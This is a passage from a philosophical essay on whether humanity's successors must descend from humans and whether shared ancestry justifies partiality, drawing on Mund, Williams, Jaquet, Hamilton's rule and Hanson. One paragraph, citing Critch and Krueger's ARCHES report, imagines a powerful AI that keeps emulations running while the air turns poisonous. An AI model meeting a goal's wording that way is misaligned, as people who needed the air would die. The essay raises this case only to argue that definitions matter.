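| Child | Half from each parent | None | Some, through genes and upbringing | Two people's cells |
| Clone | Nearly all from one person | None | Some, as between identical twins | One person's cell and a donor's egg |
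| Emulation | None that build a body | All that the scan captures | All that the scan captures | A scan of one person's brain |
| Trained AI | None | None, only what people wrote about theirs | Some, from many writers and the developers' choices | Many people's writing |

An emulation could store the genome of the person it was copied from in a file. A very detailed emulation might have to model the genes that neurons switch on when they store memories. But in neither case would the genes build a body or go into an egg or sperm.

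Copying a person's memories into an emulation is still only a hope. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, helps run a journal club linked to a $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration that someone can read a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. Capturing what is distinctive about one person is also hard. Researchers already build rough models of individual brains called digital twins, but an article in MedBound Times calls most of them "more like distant cousins". Most perform hardly any better than they would with a stranger's wiring.

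Given the table, it is hard to say that descent depends on how much passes from one being to another. A clone gets twice as much of one person's DNA as a child does, but hardly anyone would say that a clone continues a family twice as well. A good emulation would get more of a person's character than either, so if quantity counted, it would be the best descendant of the three.

Closeness to an original can't be enough for descent either, since nobody calls a death mask a descendant of the person whose face it copies. An emulation has a better claim because it could go on doing what its original did, such as arguing with her brother or finishing her novel. It could also produce more beings like itself. Griesemer's requirement of material overlap would still exclude it, but would also exclude the child grown from the DNA file. A defender of descent can include the child and still exclude emulations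 by requiring that the copied information be used to grow a living body. The defender then has to explain why growing a body matters so much more than keeping a mind.

### The same person or a new one

Suppose Ana is dying and agrees to a brain scan. A program then starts up, remembers her childhood and asks for her husband. If Ana has survived, the program is Ana rather than her descendant, because nobody is their own descendant. Her parents are the same two people as before the scan. A population of uploaded survivors would therefore have human parents, and would pass the test of descent in the ordinary sense of the word.

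If Ana hasn't survived, the program is someone new, linked to her only by copying. Whether it descends from humans then depends on whether copying a brain is a form of reproduction. So we can't apply the descent criterion to emulations until we know whether people survive uploading, which is one of the questions philosophers disagree about most. Ana died with her body if people are human organisms, but she may have survived if people are minds and a computer can run the same mind.

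Some transhumanists, presumably including Bostrom, believe that they could survive in a computer. Sauchelli argues that they can't also define the "us" in "a risk to us" by his property H, which belongs only to *Homo sapiens* and organisms properly related to it. By their own account, they might all survive an event that left nobody with H.

This argument relies on his assumption that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, which someone could reject. A village ends when everyone moves to the city, though nobody has died, and humanity might likewise end when everyone uploads. A transhumanist who said this could keep both the biological definition of humanity and the belief that people survive uploading. But the end of humanity would then be a much smaller loss than the word "extinction" suggests, and it would be strange to list it with catastrophes such as asteroid strikes.

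### If only emulations remain

Finneron-Burns defines humanity biologically. Uploads have no human bodies, so by her definition humanity would end if they replaced us, however cultured, happy and long-lived they were. She bases her argument for requiring human bodies on the kinship we feel with our own kind.

Sauchelli objects that a feeling of kinship should guide a choice between policies only if there is a strong enough reason behind it. Finneron-Burns's view also faces another difficulty. If bodies matter because of felt kinship, that feeling could also count in favour of emulations. A man who talked every evening with an emulation of his late wife might feel more kinship with it than with any stranger who had a body. Finneron-Burns could reply that the man is mistaken about what he is talking to, but then something other than the feeling determines who counts as kin.

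In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research to prevent human extinction, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger ask whether humanity should count as extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations continue to operate. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer would make little difference to most current approaches to safety, though they allow that it could become important.

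That was reasonable for research in 2020, but whether emulations count as humanity would matter a great deal to anyone who instructed a powerful AI system to keep humanity alive. As Critch and Krueger stress, people need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. A system that let the air become poisonous but kept a billion emulations running would have succeeded if "humanity" includes emulations and failed completely if it doesn't. This outcome would be wrong under either definition, because the people who needed the air would have suffocated.

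A gentler case would be a stronger objection to the biological view. In this case, everyone chooses to upload during a long environmental disaster, and a century later the emulations grow human bodies from stored genomes and move into them. Sauchelli mentions a similar return for people who had replaced their bodies with machinery. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity went extinct and then came back. It seems more natural to say that humanity spent a hundred years in computers, at least if the people in the new bodies remembered uploading.

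Whether emulations would be conscious matters to whether Ana survives, since on most psychological views she couldn't survive as something that felt nothing. It also matters to whether a world of emulations would be worth having. But if the emulation is a copy and not Ana herself, its claim to descend from her rests on the copying, which happened whether or not the copy feels anything. Similarly, a baby born without any capacity for consciousness still descends from its parents, and being conscious wouldn't make an alien our descendant.

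### Copies of copies

Emulations could reproduce without partners. If Ana's brain were emulated, the file could run on a thousand computers, and each copy would share her memories up to the moment of copying and then develop separately. Each copy has only one predecessor, so the branches of the family tree never join.

When emulations reproduce by copying, most of the originals can end up with no successors, whereas most people in a population that has children in the ordinary way eventually become ancestors of everyone. For example, a million emulations might be made, one from each of a million people, and then replaced in each round by a million copies, each of a randomly chosen member of the previous round. After about two million rounds on average, all of them will be copies of a single person, and the other 999,999 originals will have no successors.

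Selection would make people's differences disappear much faster. Critch and Krueger cite Robin Hanson's picture of an economy in which emulations do most of the work and people modify and select them for how well they do it. If employers copied one worker 10 per cent more often than the rest in every round, her copies would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 145 rounds. Eventually, every emulation might be a copy of her. If descent by copying is sufficient, humanity would continue through those copies, even though nearly everything that made people different from one another would be gone.

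Merging could rejoin the branches. If engineers combined Ana's emulation with Ben's, the result would have two predecessors, as a child does, and might remember both Ana's wedding and Ben's. Nobody knows how to do this. The brains of different flies share much the same plan, but no neuron in Ana's cortex has an exact counterpart in Ben's, so engineers couldn't simply take half from each.

Editing an emulation raises the same difficulty as changing an embryo's DNA, but the changes could go further because an emulation doesn't have to develop in a womb. To make a copy accept longer working hours, an owner might remove its boredom, then its grief, then its memory of a disapproving mother. Each version would still be a copy of the one before, with small changes. After ten thousand versions, the latest might resemble Ana no more than we resemble our fish ancestors, and it would descend from her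 as we descend from them.

Some emulations would be engineers, and they could write new minds from scratch. Those minds would have the same relation to their makers that today's AI systems have to human programmers. They wouldn't be our descendants just because their makers were copied from humans, unless every AI system built by people already counts as a descendant.

Most new minds would probably fall in between, because engineers reuse what works. A designer might keep the part of Ana's brain that recognises faces and write the rest from scratch. We could measure descent by the share of a mind that came from a human brain, but we would need a threshold, as we did with the Neanderthals. Together, a trillion such minds would contain far more of Ana than existed while she was alive, but she would live on in them about as much as Neanderthals live on in us.

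## Does shared ancestry give us a moral reason to favour anyone?

Even if we could work out which successors descend from us, we would still need a reason to prefer them. Family ties seem to give us one. Most people think they are allowed to do more for a sister than for a stranger, and many think they are obliged to. If shared parents are part of the reason, a weaker form of that reason might apply to everyone who shares our ancestors, which means all of humanity. The philosopher Gerald Paske compared humanity to a family in this way when discussing abortion. He thought that members of the human family have claims on one another that outsiders lack, and that we may favour our family as long as we don't violate anyone else's rights.

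Morality can allow partiality or require it. You may spend an evening with a friend when you could do more good at a soup kitchen, but parents must feed their children. In *The ethics of partiality*, Lange (2022) calls duties that come from a special relationship "associative duties". The people we might owe them to include family, friends, compatriots and "even members of the same species". These duties can be demanding. You might have to risk drowning to save your own child from a river, but not to save a stranger.

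Lange discusses two objections to associative duties, and both seem to apply to ancestry. One is that the duties bind people who never agreed to them, and nobody chooses their ancestors. The other is that they are unfair to outsiders. If A and B become close in a society of three, each gains a friend and also gets priority from that friend, so C comes last whenever there isn't enough help for everyone. One reply is that A and B now owe each other more without owing C any less. That sounds right for birthday presents, but it is less convincing for handing on the Earth, because one successor may get it only if another doesn't.

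### Three theories of partiality

Suppose a woman can save either her brother or a stranger from a burning house, and she saves her brother. Simon Keller's *Partiality* (2013) distinguishes three accounts of why this is permissible. On the projects view, her reason comes from her brother's place in her life and commitments. On the relationships view, it comes from the value of the relationship itself. On the individuals view, which Keller defends, it comes from the value of her brother. Keller thinks the other two views fail to capture what it is like to act well towards someone close. During the rescue, the woman is presumably thinking about her brother, not about her commitments or the state of their relationship.

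On the projects view, ancestry gives a reason to anyone who has built a life around it. A man who has spent thirty years on his family's history, and hopes his great-grandchildren will add to it, has a reason to care about his line that his sister, who finds the subject tedious, lacks. An engineer who has spent her career building a machine mind has the same kind of reason to favour the machine.

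The relationships view justifies partiality only where there is a relationship worth valuing. Two cousins who have never heard of each other are connected by descent, just as two people born on the same day are connected by their birth date, but neither pair has much of a relationship. A defender could say that common descent is valuable even when nobody knows about it, but that assumes the claim we hoped a theory of partiality would support.

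Anyone who holds the individuals view has to explain why the woman should respond more to her brother than to the lodger, who is worth just as much. The natural answer is that her relationship with her brother gives her a special reason to care about his safety. Shared ancestry might give people who have never met the same kind of reason to care about each other. But it wouldn't be the source of anyone's value, so a successor without human ancestors could be worth as much as one with them.

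### The seventh cousin

In *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* (2019), the philosopher Josh Mund tests whether ancestry matters in its own right. He defines the genealogical distance between two people as the number of generations from one of them up to their most recent common ancestor and back down to the other. Siblings are at distance 2, one step up to a parent and one down. First cousins are at distance 4 and seventh cousins at distance 16.

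Mund criticises an argument that we should put humans before animals because humans are more closely related to each other. Its first premise is that even the two most distantly related people alive (fiftieth cousins, by one 1978 estimate) are related closely enough to have a substantial reason to favour each other. Its second premise is that even the closest relation between a human and an animal gives no such reason, or a much weaker one. Mund thinks this argument is better than most of its rivals. An argument from rationality may leave out people with severe cognitive disabilities, but this one includes them because they have human ancestors like everyone else.

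Mund rejects the first premise by comparing two visitors. The first introduces himself as your seventh cousin, with whom you have never been in contact. He is in serious financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a sizable loan from you would probably get him out of it. Other people care about him but can't afford to help. The second visitor, whom Mund calls Unrelated, is in the same trouble and has led much the same life, but he has no biological parents. Scientists made him from nonliving matter, at a stage of development like that of a human infant. If all life on Earth has a single origin, you are therefore more closely related to a cabbage than to him. Even he doesn't know how he was made, because someone sent him for adoption by mistake and the scientists died without telling anyone.

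Mund finds it obvious that you have equally strong reasons to help both men, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that your reasons to help the cousin are at most negligibly stronger. He adds the premise that the reason ancestry gives you to help someone never gets stronger as the relation becomes more distant. So if that reason is negligible at distance 16, it is negligible at every greater distance. That covers the most distantly related people alive and most of the strangers you will ever meet.

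The premise about distance is hard to deny, but the comparison between the visitors is easier to question, because Unrelated is a very unusual outsider. He has a human body, human parents who raised him and a human life, much like the children whom the last generation might build from raw materials. Perhaps ancestry adds nothing for someone who already belongs in all these other ways, but matters for someone who doesn't. For example, many people feel that a girl so severely disabled that she will never speak or recognise anyone is one of us because she was born to us. But it is hard to believe that we would owe less care to a girl with the same disability whom scientists had made from nonliving matter.

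### The long-lost brother

Most people judge a closer relative differently. Mund agrees that if the man at the door were a brother you had never heard of, you would have a substantially stronger reason to help him than to help Unrelated. Yet you and he share no history and have made each other no promises.

Ancestry might matter a great deal at distance 2 and hardly at all by distance 16, and the argument about seventh cousins would still hold. Mund prefers another explanation, the Valuable Social Norm View. People benefit greatly from having a few others who put them first. The custom of favouring close relatives gives most people such a group, and everyone who follows the custom strengthens it a little. The custom isn't ideal, since some people have no close relatives, but it is well established, and few people would follow the example of someone who departed from it.

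A custom of slightly favouring distant relatives, by contrast, would give little comfort, since your several thousand seventh cousins would each put you only marginally ahead of a stranger. It would also sometimes lead people to pass over someone in greater need. Mund accepts that only evidence could settle whether the custom would do more good than harm, but he thinks it unlikely.

Mund's explanation of why we favour a brother seems incomplete. Suppose you could pay off your brother's debts anonymously, and nobody, including him, would ever learn that you were related. Your gift would do nothing to sustain the custom he appeals to, but many people would still feel a stronger reason to make it than to pay a stranger's debts. Mund could say that the custom has shaped our feelings so that they persist even where it serves no purpose. Or he could concede that the tie between brothers matters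 in itself and keep his conclusion about anyone more distantly related.

### Descendants instead of cousins

Mund's visitors are a cousin and a stranger, whereas the evolved and edited humans of the far future would be our descendants. If we count generations in the same way, a child is at distance 1 from you and a grandchild at distance 2. A descendant sixteen generations from now, about 460 years at 29 years a generation, is as far from you as a seventh cousin. Descendants a million years from now would be more than 34,000 generations away. If distance is all that matters, ancestry gives you no more reason to favour them than to favour Unrelated.

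Descendants may have a claim that cousins lack, though, because we help to bring them into existence. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a sperm donor who has given up all rights to the resulting child and then learns that the child will die without his bone marrow. It seems plausible that he ought to donate it, and McMahan thinks the biological relation is at least part of the reason. But the donor also chose to help create a child. Bruce did not, because a clinic gave his stored sperm to a stranger by mistake, yet he is equally a biological father. If he has a weaker reason to donate his marrow than McMahan's donor, then responsibility for the child's existence explains a good part of the donor's obligation. People who build conscious machines are also responsible for the machines' existence.

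Partiality towards descendants is also difficult to justify before they exist. *Parental Partiality and Future Children* treats partiality towards children not yet conceived as the hardest kind of parental partiality to defend. Prospective parents have no child yet to know or love. Our descendants in the year 30,000 don't exist yet either, and unlike prospective parents, we won't live to form a relationship with them.

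A defender of descent can reply that these arguments concern ties between individuals, whereas the descent criterion is about populations. You and your seventh cousin may share only two of the 256 ancestors each of you had eight generations ago. But if a future population descended entirely from humans, all of its ancestors living today would be human. Its tie to humanity as a whole would not have weakened, even though its tie to you or me had.

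This is a good reply to the argument from distance, and groups can have obligations that their members don't have individually. A choir may owe its founder a memorial concert even if no current member ever met her. But a choir lasts by recruiting new members, and it makes no difference whether they are descended from the founder. So a tie between groups still needs something to give it moral weight, and there are reasons to doubt that birth does this.

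The sacrifices of earlier generations might give us a reason to favour successors descended from humans. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if everyone now alive agreed to let humanity die out, this would wrong our forebears, who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. Whether successors without human ancestors could make them worthwhile presumably depends on what the sacrifices were for. A woman who went hungry so that her grandchildren could eat was thinking of her family, but an astronomer who ruined his eyes making star charts might have been content for anyone to use the charts.

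Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter when humanity disappears, but that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. He compares this with the ordinary wish to have children and leave behind something one values, and warns that people can take this wish too far. This is a partial reason, of the kind that Greaves's impartial definition of catastrophe leaves out. But the wish to be remembered and have our work carried on is a wish for readers and colleagues as much as for offspring.

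### If closer relatives count for more

Mund notes that if reasons grow stronger with relatedness, we have stronger reasons to help some humans than others. Members of an ethnic group usually have more recent common ancestors with one another than with outsiders, so this view has the ugly consequence that a Korean would have more reason to help a Korean stranger than a Peruvian one, just because of their family trees. The same reasoning would apply to successors. A government choosing 20,000 people for a ship to another star could justify picking them all from the country's largest ethnic group because the colonists' descendants would then be more closely related to most of its citizens.

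Fiftieth cousins are at distance 102, while a human and a chimpanzee are at a distance of roughly half a million, if their lineages separated six or seven million years ago. On that scale, the distance between a Korean and a Peruvian is tiny, and a defender might hope that such differences are too small to matter. But a brother is then barely closer to us than a stranger, and the special claims of brothers were the reason for thinking that ancestry mattered in the first place. If the reasons to favour relatives weaken quickly enough with distance to explain why a brother comes before a stranger, they will either have disappeared by the seventh cousin or support favouring one's own ethnic group. They could weaken slowly enough to give all humans nearly equal claims, but then they would no longer explain the special claims of family.

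Mund also describes a version with a cut-off, in which everyone related to you more closely than a certain degree has an equal claim on you and everyone beyond it has none. If the cut-off lies between the most distantly related humans and our closest animal relatives, no human has a stronger claim than another. But we would put it there because we had already decided to include all humans and no animals, not because closeness itself gives us a reason to. Another problem is that as the colonists and the people who stayed on Earth became more distantly related, they would eventually pass the cut-off and lose their special reasons to help each other, which is strange because nothing else between them would have changed.

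Others think that some partiality towards one's own group is harmless. In *Slandering Speciesism*, Roger Wertheimer says that he gives money to a Jewish charity while his stepsons support the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and he sees nothing wrong with either. In his view, favouring one's group becomes noxious when it comes with the belief that outsiders deserve little regard. This distinction is sensible, but these charities respond to particular histories of persecution and need. It would be much odder to give to a group just because one shares a more recent ancestor with its members than with outsiders.

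Lange, in *Partiality and Meaning*, asks why love and friendship support partiality when racist commitments don't. He answers that legitimate partiality is meaningful, in the sense that it takes us beyond our own limitations and connects us with things that have value independently of us. Loving a friend does this, but caring about a line of descent seems to do it only if the people in that line, or what they do, are worth caring about, and we can't tell that from their pedigree alone.

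### Loyalty to the species

Bernard Williams defended a loyalty to humans that doesn't depend on how closely people are related. Critics of speciesism, which means giving more or less weight to similar interests according to species, had compared favouring humans with racism. According to *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's notice for a lecture he gave there, Williams thought these critics were trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

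Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out an argument for favouring human beings. There is no cosmic point of view from which humans matter more than other creatures, but it is enough that they matter more to us. A critic who says that we should care about rationality or self-awareness instead has to explain why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, being human matters for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, the critic is relying on the cosmic scale of importance that was meant to be an illusion.

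Many philosophers appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's experiences impartially. Williams replies that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu object that the observer would also take in all the happiness. Grau answers that a sane and decent person who felt that much pain would be beyond consolation. He may be right about such a person, but a judge can weigh two injuries without feeling either, and perhaps the observer can too. Williams's main point still stands, because impartiality is no more built into the universe than humanity's importance is.

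Williams then imagined wiser, better-informed aliens who conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the world. He suspected that his opponents might collaborate with them. He thought the rest of us would resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its culture against a power that wanted to absorb it. He knew that such loyalties have excused much lying and violence, but he didn't count our sense of ethical identity as a species among the "many things to loathe about human beings".

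This is a strong defence of people who refuse to hand over the world when asked, but it gives less support to the descent criterion. The aliens threaten existing people who want to go on living in their own way, and you don't need a view about ancestry to side with the victims. Savulescu also asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that the everyday idea covers both the silicon people and the carbon people. On that reading, species loyalty can include people whose ancestors were never *Homo sapiens*, so it isn't loyalty to a lineage.

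Wertheimer's position is similar in this respect. He argues that any rule about how to treat others needs some category of beings to which we belong, and that our most basic category is our species. We are bound to other humans by the relation of sharing a nature with them. On his account, being human is enough for full moral standing but isn't necessary. Every society he knows of has been able to imagine nonhuman equals, such as the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina.

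Qi (2016), in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, defends what he calls mitigated speciesism. He thinks that membership of the same species creates special obligations, but he places three constraints on them:

- The interests must be comparable. You may give the last piece of cake to your own child when another child wants it equally, but not when the other child is starving.
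- The resources must be private. You may spend your own money on your son, but you may not give him a public job for which someone else is better qualified.
- The obligation must be to help. A father may save his own child first from drowning, but he may not rob another starving child to feed her.

By "the same species" Qi means not only shared biology but also qualities such as self-consciousness, and common values, emotional attachments and social bonds, whether actual or potential. A critic might say that his argument would also permit mitigated racism. Qi answers that mitigated racism might not be so bad within the three constraints, and gives the example of a woman who can save only one of two drowning children and chooses the girl. This preference based on sex is easier to accept than one based on race. If volunteer lifeguards routinely chose children of their own race, few of us would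 think that being volunteers made it acceptable.

Qi's constraints leave little room for species loyalty in choosing successors. Who inherits the Earth is clearly a public decision, and he counts natural habitats as public resources that belong to every species. You could leave your savings to a fund for human descendants, but a government couldn't appeal to species loyalty to give them the planet. The constraints apply less clearly when the rival successors don't exist yet. A government that declines to build a new kind of mind deprives nobody of a fair share, because no such mind exists to be owed one.

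### Ancestry as a stand-in

Many people who prefer human descendants would, if pressed, give reasons other than descent. They might say that our descendants would almost certainly be conscious, or would be kinder to the people still alive. Jaquet (2024) argues in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that such reasons can't justify preferring a species. According to his principle of concordance, a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature, meaning that the feature actually causes the treatment.

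He illustrates the principle with a planet where all the hairy inhabitants are happy and all the bald ones are sad. Rick gives more weight to the interests of the bald because he thinks sad people should come first. Rick isn't a racist, since he favours them for being sad. Someone who favoured them for being bald would be a racist, and couldn't excuse it by pointing out that they were also sad.

Rick could use baldness as a sign of sadness, as many of us use a nervous system as a sign that an animal can feel. In a later version of the story, baldness is only roughly correlated with sadness, and then a parasite that lives on hair makes the hairy inhabitants just as miserable. Rick stops favouring the bald as soon as he learns this, which shows that he cared about misery all along. Similarly, suppose someone who favours human descendants learned that some AI systems were as conscious and as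 kind as those descendants would be. If they would then stop preferring the descendants, ancestry was only a sign of what they cared about. Otherwise, consciousness and kindness can't justify their preference.

Jaquet admits that his principle doesn't work against someone who stops favouring humans as such and openly favours some other feature that humans have. It also doesn't work against someone who thinks ancestry matters in itself. He calls being born of human parents morally irrelevant, but gives little support for this in the paper. He argues more generally that biological attributes such as skin colour don't determine what we owe anyone. But ancestry is a fact about the past, and some facts about the past matter morally, such as whether I promised to meet you. Mund's case of the visitors is better evidence that ancestry doesn't matter morally, because it tests ancestry directly.

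The principle may also be too strict. On Mund's account of the long-lost brother, you help him because he is your brother, but the good that the custom does justifies you. That looks like the mismatch between motive and justification that Jaquet forbids, but it doesn't seem wrong to help a brother for that reason. If a custom can justify a motive in this way, a custom of caring about human descendants might be justified too, provided it did enough good, for instance by leading people to look after the climate for the sake of great-grandchildren they will never meet. But that argument depends on the effects of caring, and it would fail wherever the custom did more harm than good.

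Williams would probably reject Sauchelli's demand that we give a reason for valuing kinship before letting it guide policy, since he thought that reasons have to start from what people already care about. That may be enough for someone deciding how to spend her own life. If she feels a bond with human descendants and nobody else has a claim on her time, she needn't prove that the bond is correct. But a policy also binds people who feel no such bond, or who feel it most strongly for their own ethnic group, and her feelings don't give them a reason to accept the policy.

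## What kind of family loyalty did evolution produce?

Across cultures, people do more for relatives than for strangers. Evolutionary biologists have a good explanation for this, which also predicts that family loyalty should extend to siblings and cousins, but not to a whole species or to descendants in the distant future.

### Hamilton's rule

Helping a relative can leave an animal with fewer offspring of its own, so one might expect natural selection to remove the habit. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained why it often doesn't. Suppose a gene variant makes a woman share her food with her sister. As a result, the woman has c fewer surviving children and her sister has b more. The sister may have inherited the same variant from the same parent. If r is the chance that she did, the variant loses out through c children and gains through rb, so it spreads when

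rb > c.

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene variant that makes a woman share with a relative spreads if rb is greater than c. Here r is their relatedness, b is the number of extra children the relative has, and c is the number of children the woman loses by sharing. For full siblings r is 1/2, because a parent has two copies of each gene and passes one of them to each child at random. If the woman has one fewer child because she shares, and her sister has three more, rb is 1.5 and the variant spreads. If she shared with a first cousin instead, rb would be only 3/8 and the variant would decline.

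Each generation on the path between two relatives halves the chance that both have the same copy of a gene. Siblings and ordinary cousins are connected through two shared ancestors, so at Mund's genealogical distance d, their relatedness is 2 × (1/2)^d.

| Relative | Distance | Relatedness | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 2 | 1/2 | 2 times the cost |
| First cousin | 4 | 1/8 | 8 times the cost |
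| Second cousin | 6 | 1/32 | 32 times the cost |
| Seventh cousin | 16 | 1/32,768 | 32,768 times the cost |

Natural selection would therefore favor lending to a seventh cousin only if the loan gave the cousin more than 32,768 times as many surviving children as it took from you. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hamilton treated negligibly small relatedness as zero. The paper defends his theory against critics who want to replace its measure of an individual's success with one that also counts the help the individual receives, but that dispute doesn't affect how closely seventh cousins are related.

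Relatedness to descendants also falls quickly. Only one line connects you to a typical descendant, so relatedness halves with each generation and is 1/65,536 after sixteen. You might have thousands of descendants by then, and selection would favor helping all of them more strongly than helping one. But our ancestors rarely had any way to help people born long after their deaths, so selection had little opportunity to shape their feelings about such distant descendants.

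### Why the rule doesn't extend to the species

Selection has not made us devoted to everyone, even though any two people have about 99.9 per cent of their DNA letters in common. A genetic variant spreads only by doing better than its alternatives. Suppose some people have a variant that makes them help whomever they meet. People with and without the variant are equally likely to receive this help, but only those with it lower their own chances of reproducing by giving it. The variant therefore declines, however much the help benefits those who receive it.

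For this reason, biologists measure relatedness against the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common formula,

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄),

where Q is the chance that helper and recipient have identical copies of the variant, and Q̄ is the same chance for two random members of the population. Suppose Q̄ is 0.9. Half the time, your sister inherited the same copy as you, and otherwise she still has a 0.9 chance of a match, so Q is 0.95 for her. This makes R equal to 0.05/0.1, or 1/2, as before. For a random stranger Q is 0.9 and R is zero.

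Kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes, predicts no loyalty to the species as a whole. People may still have evolved to prefer human company to that of wolves because other humans can talk, trade and help with hunting, but kin selection would not explain that preference.

### How people recognise their relatives

Animals can't see each other's DNA, so those that favour relatives have to rely on signs of relatedness. Many nesting birds treat any chick in the nest as their own, and cuckoos exploit this. Belding's ground squirrels rely partly on growing up together. When researchers moved newborns between litters, unrelated squirrels that grew up together were as peaceful towards one another as real siblings. Sisters reared apart were also less aggressive to each other than unrelated females, probably because they recognised a similar smell.

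Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed two signs that people use to recognize siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, who is then almost certainly a sibling. A younger child can't have seen this happen with an older sibling, but can go by how long the two have lived together.

More than 600 people took part in the research. In the part about helping, 154 students aged 16 to 21 reported on 287 siblings. They said how many favours they had done each one in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. The researchers added the answers to make a score from 0 to 16. In 185 of the pairs, the student had not been in a position to see their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn. In these pairs, the score rose with the number of years the two had lived together up to age 18 (a correlation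 of 0.41). In the other 102 pairs, the average score was higher (8.5 compared with 7.0), but years together made almost no difference. Disgust at the idea of sex with a sibling followed a similar pattern.

Years of living together also predicted students' helpfulness towards 22 older stepsiblings and adoptive siblings, with a correlation of 0.38, although the students knew they weren't biologically related. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with living together producing some of the loyalty siblings feel by itself.

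The study is correlational, and nobody checked what the students had seen as children. The researchers assumed that a student had seen the mother's care if the two siblings had lived together from the younger one's birth and the student was certain that they had the same biological mother. Beliefs about relatedness also mattered more for helping than the paper's main conclusion suggests. Among younger siblings, these beliefs still predicted helping after the researchers adjusted for years lived together (a correlation of 0.29), whereas years together predicted helping only weakly after they adjusted for belief (0.12).

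Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the test in six samples. Five were students in California, Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina, and the sixth was villagers in Dominica, who said, among other things, how willing they would be to serve some of a sibling's jail sentence. The pattern appeared clearly in five samples and weakly in Argentina. Lieberman was one of the researchers, and the students in the first Californian sample have the same age range and average age as those in the 2007 study, so the two samples may include many of the same people. Reported relatedness again independently predicted helping. Seeing a father care for the newborn made no detectable difference, though the samples were too small to rule one out.

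A Hungarian team found something similar with different methods. For *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020), Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues collected 330 questionnaires from 196 people about their relationships with siblings. Closer relatives got on better if they had grown up apart, but relatedness made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship between siblings who had lived together. Only 21 of the questionnaires were about stepsiblings, so the study mainly compares full siblings with half-siblings.

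The team also describes an earlier study of a polygynous Mormon community, where parents expected children to treat full and half-siblings alike, but as adults the children felt closer to their full siblings. They may have been responding to maternal care rather than to genetic relatedness itself, because the half-siblings had different mothers and a child would have seen their own mother caring for only the full siblings.

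The evidence about incest is less consistent. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports that years living with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust at incest but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not, the reverse of what the theory implies.

Even if the details change, these signs of kinship come from upbringing and don't reveal anyone's DNA. They usually identify relatives correctly because most mothers raise their own children. An adopted baby sister can set off much the same feelings as a biological one. You never lived with Mund's long-lost brother or saw your mother hold him, so he sets off neither response, and whatever you feel for him must begin with being told who he is. In the last generation's nursery, children from frozen embryos and children built from raw materials would grow up together and presumably come to feel like siblings,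 so the loyalty that evolution produced would not separate those with human ancestors from those without.

### Hanson's evolutionary mistake

Robin Hanson, who counts future AIs as our descendants, thinks natural selection supports a much more generous attitude to them. His reason, given in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, is that evolved creatures distrust rivals, even similar ones, but indulge descendants, even very different ones. In his Quillette article, he concludes that anyone whose instinct is to fight AIs for being strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

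Hanson compares AIs to people who might settle in space. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth for fear that the settlers' descendants would one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. Hanson replies that neither the space descendants nor the Earth descendants exist yet, so it makes no evolutionary sense to be hostile to one of them now.

The argument has some force against people who object to AI only because it would be strange. If your great-grandchildren had gills, selection would not favour abandoning them for that reason. But parents' indulgence evolved when children closely resembled their parents, so selection has done little to shape how parents treat very strange descendants. Small birds that feed an enormous cuckoo chick are indulging an unrelated animal, and they lose their own young as a result.

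### The genes behind the instinct

Parental devotion evolved because the gene variants that encouraged it were often present in the children who benefited. AI systems don't carry those variants. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, gives the example of animals that adopt infants at random from the whole species. They raise more young than their neighbours, so in one sense they have more descendants. But the adopted infants are no more likely than average to carry the variants that led their carers to adopt, so selection doesn't favour the habit. On this view, people can love adopted children because a disposition that evolved for relatives also extends to others.

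Hanson could correctly answer that Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on DNA. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve among robots with artificial genomes. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, relatedness in the most general version of the rule need not involve kinship. Biologists' standard example is a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one.

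But in each of these cases, whatever causes the helping also tends to be present in those who receive the help. Something similar might happen through culture if people had a habit of indulging AIs and the AIs taught it to more people. The habit could then spread whether or not it was good for anyone. But it would be a new habit, and Hanson's talk of evolved instincts suggests an old one. In *Are AIs really our descendants?*, Tim Tyler describes people's resistance to AI as "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage". From the first lineage's point of view, that complaint is not a mistake.

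### Descendants who are also rivals

Hanson concedes that taking sides might make sense once Earth people and space people both existed. AI systems already exist alongside us, and future ones could compete with living people for work, land and electricity. He also allows that some hostility to settling space might make sense for people who expect their descendants to be less suited to it. For AI, that exception covers nearly everyone, since their biological descendants will be human.

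Parents and their descendants can still be rivals. A mother is equally related to her two sons, but each son is twice as related to himself as to his brother. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that selection therefore favours children who demand more than it is in their mother's interests to give.

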